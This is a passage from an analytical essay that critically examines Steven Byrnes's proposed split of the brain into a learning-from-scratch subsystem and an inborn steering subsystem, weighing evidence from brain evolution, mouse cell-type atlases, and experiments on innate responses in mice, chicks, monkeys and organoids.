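Until July 2024, Byrnes counted the whole telencephalon, the largest part of the forebrain, as learning from scratch. He then decided this was too broad and kept only the cortex and striatum in the learner. This left out the pallidum, the third part of the telencephalon in the anatomist Larry Swanson's division, which is based on how the telencephalon forms in the embryo. Byrnes had come to see parts of the pallidum as basically an extension of a brainstem system that regulates arousal. He wrote that other parts could be counted as inside or outside the learner, depending on where one draws the boundary for a learning algorithm's inputs and outputs.

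He removed the thalamus for a different reason, to avoid claiming too much. He still thinks one of its main roles is to form part of the cortex's learning algorithm, but it does other things too.

Some judgments about inputs and outputs are harmless. Suppose a structure receives the learner's output y and passes on p(y), where the genome fixes p. One person can treat p as the learner's last, unadjustable layer, which makes it part of the architecture A. Another can treat it as the first step of the steerer. They will predict the same behaviour, recordings and effects of injury, and will disagree only about whether to call the structure part of the learner and what percentage of the brain the learner therefore occupies.

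Other judgments would change the theory. When one cortical area trains another, Byrnes would describe the connection as part of the cortex's architecture, which he calls "just a way of talking". That is reasonable if the area doing the training itself learned from scratch. But if that area contained a useful standard from the start, the cortex would have its own inborn teacher, however the connection was described.

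A charitable reading of the 2024 change treats it as normal scientific progress. Bechtel describes how Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex, and how Carl Wernicke later distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. Bechtel sees a major virtue in starting with a simple proposal, because new evidence can expose its faults and suggest how to revise it. Byrnes narrowed his claim, gave his reasons and published a record of the change. Cooper and Peebles (2017), in *On the relation between Marr’s levels*, argue that requiring an exact match between levels is too strict, so a few structures that don't fit neatly need not count against a good description.

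Chen and Macosko provide some support for the new border. They report that nerve cell types in the mouse brain are most varied in deep regions that include the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The two structures that Byrnes removed therefore resemble his steerer in this respect, although he did not mention cell types when he explained the change. Chen and Macosko also place the pallidum in the steerer.

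On the less charitable view, Byrnes could respond to any awkward finding by moving the boundary between the two subsystems. He defines the Learning Subsystem as the part of the brain that learns from scratch, so no experiment could show that it doesn't. If some area of cortex had a useful inborn function, he could say that the area had always belonged to the steerer. After enough changes of this kind, the claim would be true only by definition.

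He has not done this so far, and his claim that the learner still makes up "more than 90%" of the brain limits how far he could go, because moving any large part of the cortex, striatum or cerebellum out of the learner would contradict that figure. The anatomical reading is the easiest to refute, so it also does the most to keep the theory testable. Someone who gives up the anatomical claims and defends only the tasks and algorithms is in greater danger of making the theory untestable.

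### Tests that do not depend on the map

Debate over the functional readings could run into the same problem as the dispute over modules. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, calls much of that dispute "frustratingly fruitless", especially because the participants could not agree on how to discover a module or justify a claim to have found one. To avoid this, defenders of the functional readings would need to say in advance what they expect to find, and to accept a failure to find it as evidence against their reading.

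One possible test comes from Byrnes's discussion of plasticity. He accepts that learning from scratch could in principle shade into the adjustment of a few inborn variables, but says that every real example he has met falls clearly into one category or the other. Researchers could choose a sample of circuits in advance and ask whether each is useful before relevant experience, how much it can learn, and whether what it learns varies from one animal to another. On the algorithmic reading, most circuits should either start useless and learn a great deal, or start useful and change in a few specific ways. Finding many circuits that start useful and also learn a great deal would count heavily against this reading, wherever in the brain they were. The people classifying the circuits should not know which region each came from, because that knowledge might influence their answers.

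The other test concerns training signals. For every learned ability, Byrnes asks how the brain learned it, what it learned from, and where that information came from. He says an ability for which nobody could answer these questions would suggest that his hypothesis is wrong. He has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain under this restriction. He expected to reach a dead end quickly if it was mistaken, but reports that the work has gone well. His success is some evidence, but he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself, and a clever theorist can often find an explanation that fits.

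An experiment would be a harder test. A mouse normally learns to avoid the corner where the dark disc appears. If an alarm from the midbrain teaches it this, then blocking the alarm during training, while leaving the mouse able to see and move, should prevent the learning. If the mouse learned just as well, that explanation would be wrong. If the same thing happened with one ability after another, and nobody could find another source for the training signals, the algorithmic reading would be hard to defend, even if its defenders had never claimed an anatomical border between the learner and the steerer.

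## Objections from brain evolution and cell types

Byrnes's model resembles the triune brain, an older theory that biologists have rejected. He acknowledges in *Two subsystems* that his Steering Subsystem "looks suspiciously like" that theory's reptilian brain. If both models contain the same mistake, the objections to the triune brain should also count against Byrnes's model.

### MacLean's three brains

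In the 1960s the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human brain is three brains that evolved one after another. In his scheme, as *Art therapy and neuroscience* describes it, the reptilian brain was responsible for instinct and routine, and consisted of the basal ganglia (a group of deep structures that includes the striatum and pallidum) and some neighbouring regions. Early mammals added the limbic system, which MacLean associated with maternal care, vocal communication and play. Later mammals added the neocortex and thalamus, for perception, reasoning and language. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, MacLean thought that each brain had its own intelligence, subjectivity and memory.

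In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen criticise the idea that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones and that the newer ones brought more complex abilities. They write that many psychologists still believe this, although neurobiologists discredited it long ago.

According to Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, early vertebrates already had almost all the basic pieces of a mammal's brain half a billion years ago. Much of the evidence comes from the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 520 million years ago. Its basal ganglia match those of mammals in all the detail that anatomists have studied. It also has a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, from which the mammalian cortex develops. Part of the lamprey's pallium contains a map of the visual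 field, and electrical stimulation of another part produces a wide range of movements. Cisek allows that lampreys and mammals might have evolved these areas separately, but thinks their connections and chemistry point to a common origin. On this view, the neocortex is a greatly enlarged part of the pallium that early vertebrates already had.

In *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) object to MacLean's division of labour, arguing that emotion and thought depend on each other and that neither has a region to itself. This objection does little to weaken Byrnes's account, because he does not assign emotion to one subsystem and thought to the other.

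### Order, grouping and procedure

The triune brain model makes one claim about the order in which brain structures evolved and another about which regions belong together. Byrnes's model adds a third, about the procedures the regions run. An objection from evolution could apply to any of these claims.

Byrnes thinks that the earliest vertebrates had a simple learning-from-scratch algorithm in the forerunner of the cortex, and that the forerunners of the hypothalamus and brainstem steered it. He doesn't claim that either part evolved first, so the objection applies to Hawkins's labels, "old brain" and "new brain", but not to Byrnes's division.

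Even so, Cisek's history suggests a rough order in which parts of the brain appeared, further back in evolution. The common ancestor of vertebrates and their nearest relatives was probably a worm-like animal whose nervous system consisted mainly of a rudimentary hypothalamus, a hindbrain and a spinal cord. When a shadow fell on it, light-sensitive cells at the front excited another group of cells, which made it swim away. Gene activity suggests that this second group corresponds to the superior colliculus, so the mouse's escape from the dark disc may descend from a reflex older than the forebrain structures in Byrnes's learner. Dopamine may also have been a control signal before it became a training signal. Cisek reports a proposal that it first switched animals between feeding on the spot and searching further away, and only later came to signal reward. This history doesn't affect the three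 readings of the split, because none of them makes a claim about when the parts evolved.

The brain's history does show that Byrnes's groups are not units of development. Cisek follows the anatomist Luis Puelles in treating the cortex as an outgrowth of one segment of the hypothalamus, whereas the cerebellum develops from the hindbrain. On this account, the cortex is closer by ancestry to the hypothalamus, which Byrnes puts in the steerer, than to the cerebellum, which he puts in the learner with the cortex. Byrnes can accept this because he sorts regions by the procedure they carry out, but he cannot cite an embryological boundary to support his list.

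Byrnes cites Cisek's paper to show that the pallium is ancient, but the tissue's age doesn't establish what it computed. In Cisek's account, one part of the early pallium learned to navigate, while another used smells and simple visual cues to guide an animal towards food. This guidance could have relied on inborn connections, learned ones or a mixture.

Cisek also makes a more general argument that directly challenges the algorithmic reading. Natural selection can only modify the development of animals that already exist, so the parts of a brain, like those of Watt's device, need not match an engineer's division of the task. Cisek suspects that familiar categories such as "attention" and "decision making" do not each correspond to a single mechanism, and the same might be true of "learning algorithm" and "reward function". He asks anyone who proposes two subsystems to explain how they could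 have developed from a single system.

Byrnes gives a date for his split but no such sequence. Cisek praises a model by Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock that nearly provides one. It begins with a circuit in the hypothalamus that matches drives to things like food. It then adds a mechanism in the pallium that learns which other events predict those things, and later adds circuits resembling parts of the amygdala and cortex. A history in which a learner evolved around an inborn evaluator is therefore the kind Cisek asks for, although nobody has shown that it happened.

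### The fruit fly's two smell pathways

Byrnes traces the split back further, citing the fruit fly's separate smell pathways to the mushroom body (its learner) and the lateral horn (part of its steerer). He thinks the mushroom body and the cortex may be homologous, meaning that both descend from one structure in the last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates, about 700 million years ago. If so, that ancestor would have had some kind of learner. Byrnes says he knows little about that animal. He also looked at the worm *C. elegans*, in which Ha and colleagues reported in 2010 that one smell pathway supports learning and another supports innate responses. He does not know whether the worm's learning pathway starts from scratch.

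Cisek's account makes the homology harder to establish. He notes that centralised brains arose in only a few lineages, including those that led to insects and vertebrates. The worm-like ancestor of vertebrates had no developed forebrain. An ancient learner could have survived in the small smell-processing region from which the forebrain later grew. If it did not, insects and vertebrates must have evolved their learners separately.

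Separate evolution would actually give Byrnes better evidence that the arrangement is useful. Let q be the chance that a lineage evolves a distinct learner and steerer if having both is an advantage, and p the chance if it is not. The evidence then favours an advantage by these ratios:

one origin: q/p
two independent origins: (q/p)²

With invented values of 0.5 for q and 0.1 for p, the ratios are 5 and 25. The real difference would be smaller, because the two lineages inherited many of the same materials, including dopamine. An arrangement that both lineages had kept for 700 million years would also probably be useful, even if it had arisen only once. Two origins would still be a good reason to think the split suits a problem many animals face, which is the "why" Marr wanted at the computational level.

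Common descent would better support specific claims about how the human learner works. For example, Byrnes uses random wiring in flies to support his view that some mammalian circuits have random wiring too. That inference is stronger if flies and mammals inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. If they evolved it separately, researchers would have to check each feature in both animals. However, separate origins would better support the task reading and the general idea of two procedures.

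Neither possibility confirms Byrnes's list of regions, since a fly has no cortex. But if two lineages had independently evolved separate places for learning and innate reactions, that would suggest some benefit in keeping them apart. All of this depends on the mushroom body starting out useless and the lateral horn starting out useful, and the existence of two pathways does not establish either.

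### The pallium in reptiles, birds and mammals

Reptiles also have a pallium. In *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) used antibodies and genetic probes to map the pallium of a turtle and a gecko. Both animals had the same organisation in several territories, including the medial and lateral cortex and the dorsal ventricular ridge, a mass of cells that bulges into the brain's fluid-filled cavity. The researchers conclude that the last common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals probably had these territories too.

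Each lineage then changed them. One part of the pallium is thick along most of its length in the turtle, but only at the front in the gecko. The gecko also has a cell group that the turtle lacks, the nucleus sphericus, which is probably for detecting chemical signals. Jiménez and colleagues attribute most of the differences to adjustments of the same genetic programs.

Biologists disagree about which parts of the brain correspond across species. One model divides the pallium into four territories, another into six, and a third treats the bird pallium as a continuous gradient. In the four-part model, the dorsal ventricular ridge of reptiles and large parts of the bird forebrain correspond to a section of the mammalian amygdala, while the neocortex has a different counterpart. *The proto-cortical amygdala* also describes both the neocortex and parts of the amygdala as products of the pallium,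 with the neocortex arranged in layers and the parts of the amygdala in clumps. This fits Byrnes's decision to count part of the amygdala as cortex.

An older review, *The telencephalon of tetrapods in evolution*, argues that birds and mammals evolved their layers independently, and that the main sensory pathways lead to different parts of the pallium in the two groups. By Byrnes's figures, the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in some parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Parrots and chimpanzees are both flexible learners, but their large telencephalons evolved separately and, if the review is right, they rely on different parts of it. That favours the functional readings, because flexible learning does not seem to require a six-layered neocortex.

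Byrnes concludes from these percentages that flexible intelligence needs a very large learner. They offer some support for this, but a cortex that started with useful weights would presumably also benefit from being bigger. Cisek gives another reason why the cortex grew in mammals. Signals from the thalamus enter the mammalian cortex in columns, which evolution could duplicate without adding much long wiring. Maps of gene activity also cannot settle whether the pallium learns from scratch. To test that, researchers have to look for inborn responses in the pallium, as they have in chicks.

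### Counting the cell types of a mouse

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) catalogued the cells of the adult mouse brain in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. They measured which genes were active in about 7 million individual cells, kept the 4 million with the best data, and used software to group cells with similar gene activity into 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 were neurons. To learn where each type is found, they cut another mouse's brain into 59 thin slices and imaged the activity of 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells.

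They sorted the neurons into six broad groups:

| Group of neurons | Clusters |
| --- | --- |
| Excitatory cells of the cortex and the rest of the pallium | 517 |
| Inhibitory cells of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory cells of the thalamus and its neighbour, the habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine cells of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
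| Inhibitory cells of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The groups overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 5,205. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have the most clusters, even though the pallium is 4 to 15 times larger than any other major division and the team sampled far more cells from it.

The total number of clusters depends heavily on method. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another whole-mouse-brain atlas with only 308 clusters. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* reports more than 5,000, but it used sequencing data from the same project as Yao and colleagues, so it is not an independent check. Comparing regions within one atlas is safer than relying on the totals.

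Chen and Macosko included the thalamus among the regions with the most varied cells, which seemed to support Byrnes's decision to remove it from the learner. But Yao and colleagues place it with the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, among the regions with fewer types for their size, so on their count the thalamus does not look much like the steerer.

### From many cell types to inborn circuits

Marblestone, in Asterisk, interprets this kind of evidence as support for Byrnes. He cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which also found a disproportionate share of the mouse's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that a steerer has to contain a lot of information about the situations its species will face, while a learner needs only a generic, somewhat random scaffold and a learning algorithm. We should therefore expect evolution to have put more specialised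 machinery into the steerer.

The argument needs a link between information and cell types. A plausible link is that if development can distinguish two neurons, it can connect them to different partners. In simulations by Stöckl and colleagues, networks with enough cell types could compute without learning. The hunger neurons are a real example, since the gene they are named after is highly active in only one or a few of the clusters found by Yao and colleagues, and those cells have inborn effects on appetite and metabolism.

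Yao and colleagues also provide evidence that cell types come mostly from development rather than experience. Transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on and off, help set a cell's identity as the brain forms. A program using only 534 transcription-factor genes sorted cells into 338 subclasses with an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.98 when it used all 8,460 marker genes.

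But having fewer types does not mean having no inborn content. Suppose the genome can set a separate chance of connection for every ordered pair of types:

517 types: 517² = 267,289 possible rules
1,404 types: 1,404² = 1,971,216 possible rules

The hypothalamic group could have about seven times as many wiring rules as the excitatory cells of the pallium. But the pallial cells could still have a quarter of a million, and some of those could give the cortex useful connections from the start. The genome may use only a small fraction of the possible rules in either place. These counts therefore show where detailed inborn wiring would be easiest to specify, but not how much of it the cortex has.

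"Diversity" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the number of clusters or to how much they differ. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have many clusters that are quite similar to one another, while the pallium, thalamus and cerebellum have fewer clusters that differ more. Yao and colleagues connect the high counts to the large number of small, distinct subregions in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A single area of cortex often contains more types than one of these subregions. Marblestone could reply that he would expect a steerer to have dozens of small, specialised cell groups, and that the mixture of types in each cortical area is standard for a learning circuit. Both replies are reasonable, but they show that the raw count needs interpretation.

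Two parts of his conclusion go beyond the data. One is that the machinery trains the cortex. A brainstem with specialised circuits for breathing, swallowing and releasing hormones would have many cell types even if it never sent the cortex a reward signal. The other is that the machinery is specific to the species, which an atlas of mouse cells alone cannot show. Researchers would have to compare related species with different ways of life and find that cell types differ more between their steerers than between their cortices.

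### What the cell types imply for the map

The atlas does not support the task reading, since cell types don't show whether one part of a brain judges how well the animal is doing. It supports the algorithmic reading a little, if having many cell types really does indicate inborn wiring. It supports the anatomical reading most, because the specialised types in the mouse brain are concentrated in regions that mostly match Byrnes's steerer. In the imagined mixed brain, with inborn and learning neurons side by side everywhere, those types should be spread fairly evenly.

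Cell types match Byrnes's division poorly around the amygdala. Yao and colleagues found that neurons at the front of the hypothalamus are very similar to those in the pallidum and in the part of the amygdala that resembles the striatum. Byrnes puts the hypothalamus and pallidum outside the learner but counts this part of the amygdala as striatum, and so as part of the learner. His border therefore separates closely related cells. The same areas, along with the hindbrain, contain most of the 26 clusters that were much more common in one sex than the other, as one might expect of inborn circuits for mating or parenting.

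Byrnes could answer that related cells can run different procedures, just as he accepts that the olfactory bulb can function like a part of the brain it did not develop from. But then cell types would be a poor guide to procedure in the hypothalamus as well as the amygdala, and Marblestone's argument would lose most of its force. If cell types are a good guide, part of the amygdala probably belongs with the steerer.

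## Evidence of inborn function inside the proposed learner

Experiments on behaviour also cast doubt on Byrnes's treatment of the amygdala. Laboratory mice that have never met a fox avoid its smell, and this reaction depends on a part of the amygdala that Byrnes assigns to the learner. Other teams have reported inborn responses in the visual cortex, the forebrain of chicks, and human brain tissue grown in the laboratory.

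An inborn response shows that a region does not learn from scratch only if it meets two conditions. It must be useful to the animal or to the next stage of processing, because Byrnes allows the learner any amount of inborn structure. It also must not come from earlier learning, which can begin in the womb. If a response meets both conditions, Byrnes has wrongly assigned that region to the learner. This counts against the algorithmic reading only if the same circuit also learns as freely as the cortex is supposed to. Otherwise, the circuit may be an inborn one in an unexpected place.

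### The smell of a fox

In *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, Root, Denny and colleagues (2014) put mice in a chamber with four quadrants, each with its own air supply. A mouse with no preference would spend 25% of its time in each quadrant. When the air in one quadrant carried TMT, a chemical in fox secretions, mice spent about 4% of their time there. A component of rose oil raised the figure to about 37%.

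The team then used a virus to give cells in the olfactory bulb a light-sensitive protein that silences them. Shining a laser on the cortical amygdala blocked the signals arriving there from the bulb while leaving the bulb's other connections working. In eleven mice, this raised the time spent in the fox quadrant from 9% to 23%, close to the 25% expected by chance. The avoidance returned when the laser was turned off. Blocking the same input also abolished the attraction to the rose scent. In five other mice, silencing the cortical amygdala's own cells nearly abolished the avoidance of the fox scent. The laser had no such effect in mice without the virus.

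Root and colleagues also tagged the cells that responded to an odour, so that a laser could later reactivate them in clean air. Mice avoided the quadrant where the laser reactivated their "fox" cells, spending 13% of their time there. They spent 36% of their time in the quadrant where it reactivated "rose" cells. Reactivating the cells for a neutral odour made no difference.

These results are hard to explain by learning. A laboratory mouse has no experience of foxes, in the womb or afterwards. If the steerer had detected the odour by another route and quickly trained the amygdala to predict the alarm, as a Thought Assessor would, the original alarm should still have worked with the amygdala silenced. Instead, silencing it removed almost all of the reaction to fox odour. In contrast, mice under the dark disc kept their inborn reaction when Conway and colleagues silenced hippocampal cells.

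The wiring also fits an inborn circuit. Each cluster of inputs in the olfactory bulb sends fibres to a consistent part of the cortical amygdala, whereas its fibres to the piriform cortex, the main smell area, spread out with no apparent order. The fruit fly similarly has one fixed and one scattered smell pathway. In the mouse, however, both pathways end inside Byrnes's learner.

*Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (2026) complicates the account of how the circuit works. It reports that the cells' activity indicates which odour is present but not whether it is good or bad. Yet stimulating the front of the area makes mice avoid a place, and stimulating the back attracts them. Whether an odour attracts or repels mice may therefore depend on where the active cells send their signals. The paper also notes disagreement over whether odour responses in this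 area have any spatial order.

Whatever the mechanism, this part of the amygdala seems to do something useful that it did not learn. Byrnes said in advance that he would not be surprised by a small cluster of cells like this, so he can move it to the steerer with little change to his theory. The algorithmic reading still holds if the circuit is an ordinary inborn one. But Root and colleagues note that the cortical amygdala may also take part in learned reactions to odours. If the same cells do both, moving the border between learner and steerer will not be enough.

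### Edges before sight

The visual cortex is a much larger part of the learner, and Byrnes could not exclude it as easily. Many of its neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons usually respond best to similar angles, so together they form an orderly map. In the comments under *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Jan pointed out that neurons are tuned to particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers have kept closed, and that the signals from the two eyes are already sorted. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) likewise describes an orderly map of edge angles in the visual cortex at birth.

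An edge detector is useful to the next stage of vision, so this is a more serious challenge than inborn structure alone. Byrnes asked whether it is still true without retinal waves, which he thinks may train the cortex before the eyes open. Jan answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Jan also described mice that lack a protein subunit called beta-2. These mice still have retinal waves, but the timing of activity across the retina is less orderly. They fail to track moving stripes, and their visual neurons have abnormal receptive fields, so the neurons respond to the wrong parts or patterns of the scene.

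A simple learning rule illustrates how waves could produce edge detectors. Suppose that a cortical neuron fires only when its total input is strong, and that each time it fires, the weight wᵢ of its connection from retinal cell i changes by

Δwᵢ = η(xᵢ − wᵢ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the retinal cell is active and 0 if silent, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Connections from active cells grow stronger and the others weaken. The front of a wave is roughly a line of active cells. If the neuron's random starting weights happen to suit fronts at one angle slightly better than others, it fires most often for those fronts, and its weights gradually match a line at that angle. When the eyes open, the neuron responds to edges. If cells along the front fire at irregular times, as they might in the beta-2 mice, there is no clear line for the weights to match.

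Learning the map from these waves would be learning from scratch, using data that the animal generates itself. Jan's evidence supports Byrnes's view more than it undermines it, but does not prove it. Blocking the waves shows that the cortex needs them, but it might need them only to keep healthy connections alive. The beta-2 mice are more informative because they have the activity without its normal pattern. Even so, the genome could supply a rough map that the waves refine. Jan also took work on neurons descended from the same parent cell as a hint that the starting connections are not random. That would be inborn structure, but researchers would still have to show that it made the cortex useful before the waves began.

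### Chicks that had never seen a face

Chicks can see and walk soon after hatching, so researchers can test them before they have learned much. Rosa Salva and Vallortigara (2010), in *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks*, found that two-day-old chicks with no experience of faces prefer simple face-like patterns. Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024), in *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, looked for neurons that respond to such a pattern.

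Researchers hatched six chicks in the dark and kept each one alone in a cage with non-reflective walls. The keepers wore masks painted black. When the chicks were between 8 and 12 days old, the researchers recorded from 540 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, a part of the pallium that combines information from several senses. A screen showed the outline of a head, and dots appeared inside it for half a second at a time. Two dots above a third made a face. The controls included the same face upside down, three dots in another arrangement, and single features such as one eye or the beak.

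Of the 540 neurons, 43 responded differently to the upright face than to all six other patterns. After shuffling the labels of the trials, Kobylkov and colleagues estimated that about 20 neurons would pass this test by chance, so nearly half of the 43 could be false positives. Another comparison is less favourable. The upside-down face had 33 selective neurons, only ten fewer than the upright one. If the two counts vary independently, the standard deviation of the gap is about

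√(43 + 33) ≈ 8.7

so a gap of ten could easily be luck. The better evidence comes from a program that had to guess from the neurons' activity which of eleven pictures a chick was seeing. Using all the recorded neurons, it identified the upright face 24% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. With only the face-selective neurons it reached 42%, but the team had chosen those neurons because they distinguished the face from most of the other pictures.

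The chicks had not seen faces, but a week with 14 hours of light a day gave them about 350,000 seconds of possible visual experience of other things. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The trained network still developed a group of face-selective units, although they were less specialised than usual. General visual learning can therefore produce some face selectivity. Kobylkov and colleagues answer that the upright and inverted patterns have virtually the same brightness and level of detail, so general features should not favour one of them. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how reliably the neurons distinguish the two patterns.

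The face signal might also come from the steerer. The nidopallium receives much of its visual input through a pathway that starts in the bird's version of the superior colliculus. Kobylkov and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this older pathway detects faces. If it does, even a randomly wired pallium would contain face-selective neurons, because one of the inputs in x in the simplified formula for random mixing, y = θ · g(Rx), would already be a face signal. Any cell that happened to receive that input strongly would respond to faces. The timing of the responses also suggests that many of the face-selective neurons are not the original detector, since about a third of them had their longest selective response only after the picture had disappeared.

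No experiment has shown that chicks need these neurons to prefer faces. *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, an earlier review, reports that damage to several parts of the forebrain impaired visual learning, but none of the damage tested by then had affected chicks' inborn tendency to approach their own kind. Root and colleagues silenced cells and saw the behaviour disappear, whereas Kobylkov and colleagues only recorded cells, so their finding is good evidence of selectivity in the pallium but not of an inborn function there.

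The amygdala may again be different. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, showed a stuffed hen to chicks with no previous visual experience. In one amygdala nucleus, more cells switched on a gene that marks recent activity than in a comparison group. This too is a recording, so it does not show what the cells do. Results in adult birds give less support to the idea of dedicated face cells. *Searching for Face-Category Representation in the Avian Visual Forebrain* found that only 15 of 407 neurons in pigeons were face-selective. Kobylkov and colleagues suggest that photographs on a flat screen, with colours that look wrong to a bird, may be worse stimuli than three dots.

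### Monkeys reared by people in masks

Arcaro and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked what develops in the cortex when an animal grows up without seeing faces. They raised three macaques from birth, and the researchers wore welders' masks whenever they handled them. The monkeys had toys and moving, fur-covered dummies, and people played with them several times a day. They could smell and hear other monkeys but not see them. Four control monkeys grew up with normal social contact.

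The team scanned both groups with functional MRI, which detects brain activity through changes in the blood. By 200 days of age, normally reared macaques have face patches, small areas in the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to objects. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) had found in *Development of the macaque face-patch system* that these patches emerge over the first year. In the monkeys that had not seen faces, the patches were weak, inconsistent or missing. Their visual cortex had generally developed well, with areas for bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand areas averaged 311 cubic millimetres, against 202 in the controls.

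Face patches appear in much the same places in every normal monkey. Arcaro and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require a genetic plan for faces. At birth, the visual cortex already contains a map in which neighbouring points correspond to neighbouring points in the field of view. Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces usually fall in the centre of view, and the patches form where the map represents the centre. Scenes fill the edges of the view, and the scene areas form where the map represents the edges. In Byrnes's terms, the map belongs to the architecture A, and the experience of faces changes the weights θ. An inborn A can therefore fix the location of a face patch without containing any information about faces.

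This is some of the best evidence for learning from scratch in the cortex, but part of it fits poorly with Byrnes's account of the steerer. When shown photographs that included both faces and hands, the control monkeys looked more at the faces, while the face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces, whereas Byrnes thinks that the human brainstem draws a newborn's attention to them. Both may be right, since the species differ and an early preference in the deprived monkeys could have faded before they first took this test at 90 days. In an older study by Sugita, face-deprived monkeys looked at faces more than objects on average. Others have cited this as proof of an inborn preference, but Arcaro and colleagues point out that the difference was not statistically significant.

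Kobylkov and colleagues object to the main result because long deprivation can damage the cortex, so an inborn face area might have withered from disuse. They add that functional MRI may miss scattered face neurons, which researchers have found in infant monkeys, though they fire less strongly than in adults. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody had found face areas at birth, and that an inborn tendency that appears only after exposure to faces is hard to distinguish from learning. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, seeing faces after the year of deprivation never brought the monkeys' face areas up to normal strength. An inborn area that had withered would explain this, but so would a learning rate that falls with age, which Byrnes counts among the learner's inborn settings.

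Studies of human newborns don't clearly solve the problem. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review, describes electrical recordings from the scalps of babies one to four days old, whose brains responded distinctively to a face-like pattern. The researchers traced part of the signal to the cortex. But scalp recordings locate a signal only approximately, and most babies see several faces in their first day.

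### Firing sequences without senses

Brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, have no eyes, ears or body, so experiments on them avoid the problem of early sensory experience. In a January 2025 preprint version of *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of human organoids on a chip with 26,400 recording sites, about a thousand of which could record at once.

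The neurons fired in bursts that lasted a few hundred milliseconds. In eight organoids, an average of 28% of the recorded units fired at least twice in every burst, and these units tended to peak in the same order each time. The order disappeared when the team shuffled the firing times while preserving each unit's average rate. Slices of cortex from newborn mice also produced ordered sequences. Flat cultures fired in bursts too, but without ordered sequences. Researchers make these cultures by separating cortical neurons and letting them reconnect in a dish, which destroys the tissue's original organisation.

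The published version by van der Molen and colleagues concludes that the sequences depend on "a preconfigured architecture established during neurodevelopment", and the comparison with flat cultures supports this. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes further and describes them as instructions "for understanding the world". An organoid has no world to understand, and the experiment did not test whether a sequence would help an animal to perceive, remember or do anything. Byrnes already accepts that a brain may start with a stock of meaningless patterns and later learn to use some of them.

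Learning could also have occurred without sensory input. The organoids had been active for months, and ordinary synaptic plasticity could have strengthened some sequences. Even if development alone produced the sequences, they would be structure without a known use, which fits both the anatomical and the algorithmic reading.

### The newborn cortex and movement

If the learner starts out useless, anything useful a newborn does must come from the steerer or from learning in the womb. Byrnes cites a 1991 paper by Morton and Johnson, who thought structures below the cortex control most of what newborns perceive and do. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has used the same paper to argue that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes later found stronger support in a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph. They claim that at birth the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face,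 head or limbs, and that such control "slowly emerges over the first postnatal year and beyond". They also think researchers on early childhood have often credited the cortex with behaviour the brainstem produces.

Even basic facts about newborn behaviour can be hard to establish. Byrnes reports that researchers have argued for decades over the popular belief that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. One rival explanation is that babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Byrnes found the imitation claim in two respected books and now distrusts experiments on newborns that he cannot check.

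If Blumberg and Adolph are right, they rule out a large class of possible counterexamples, because a cortex that does not control movement cannot be producing a newborn's useful movements. But the late start of cortical control does not show that the cortex has to learn that control, because inborn circuits can also mature slowly. Mice do not reliably escape from the dark disc until they are several weeks old, and Byrnes classifies that reaction as inborn. A cortex could have useful connections at birth that do not yet reach the muscles. The evidence on movement is also of little use for judging perception, where an edge detector could be useful to other parts of the cortex before any of them can move a limb.

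### Evolution as pretraining

Many opponents of learning from scratch think that evolution pretrains the cortex. In machine learning, engineers often pretrain a network on a large, general collection of data and then train it further on a particular task. The network starts the task with useful weights and continues to learn. Evolution cannot copy the synapses that a parent has trained, but it can favour genomes that give newborns better starting weights:

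θ(0) = D(γ)

Here γ is the genome and D is the process of development that turns it into connections. In 2019 Zador called the limit on what can pass from the genome to the connections the "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev's team, which included Zador and Alexei Koulakov, later built compressed networks that show useful starting weights can pass through it.

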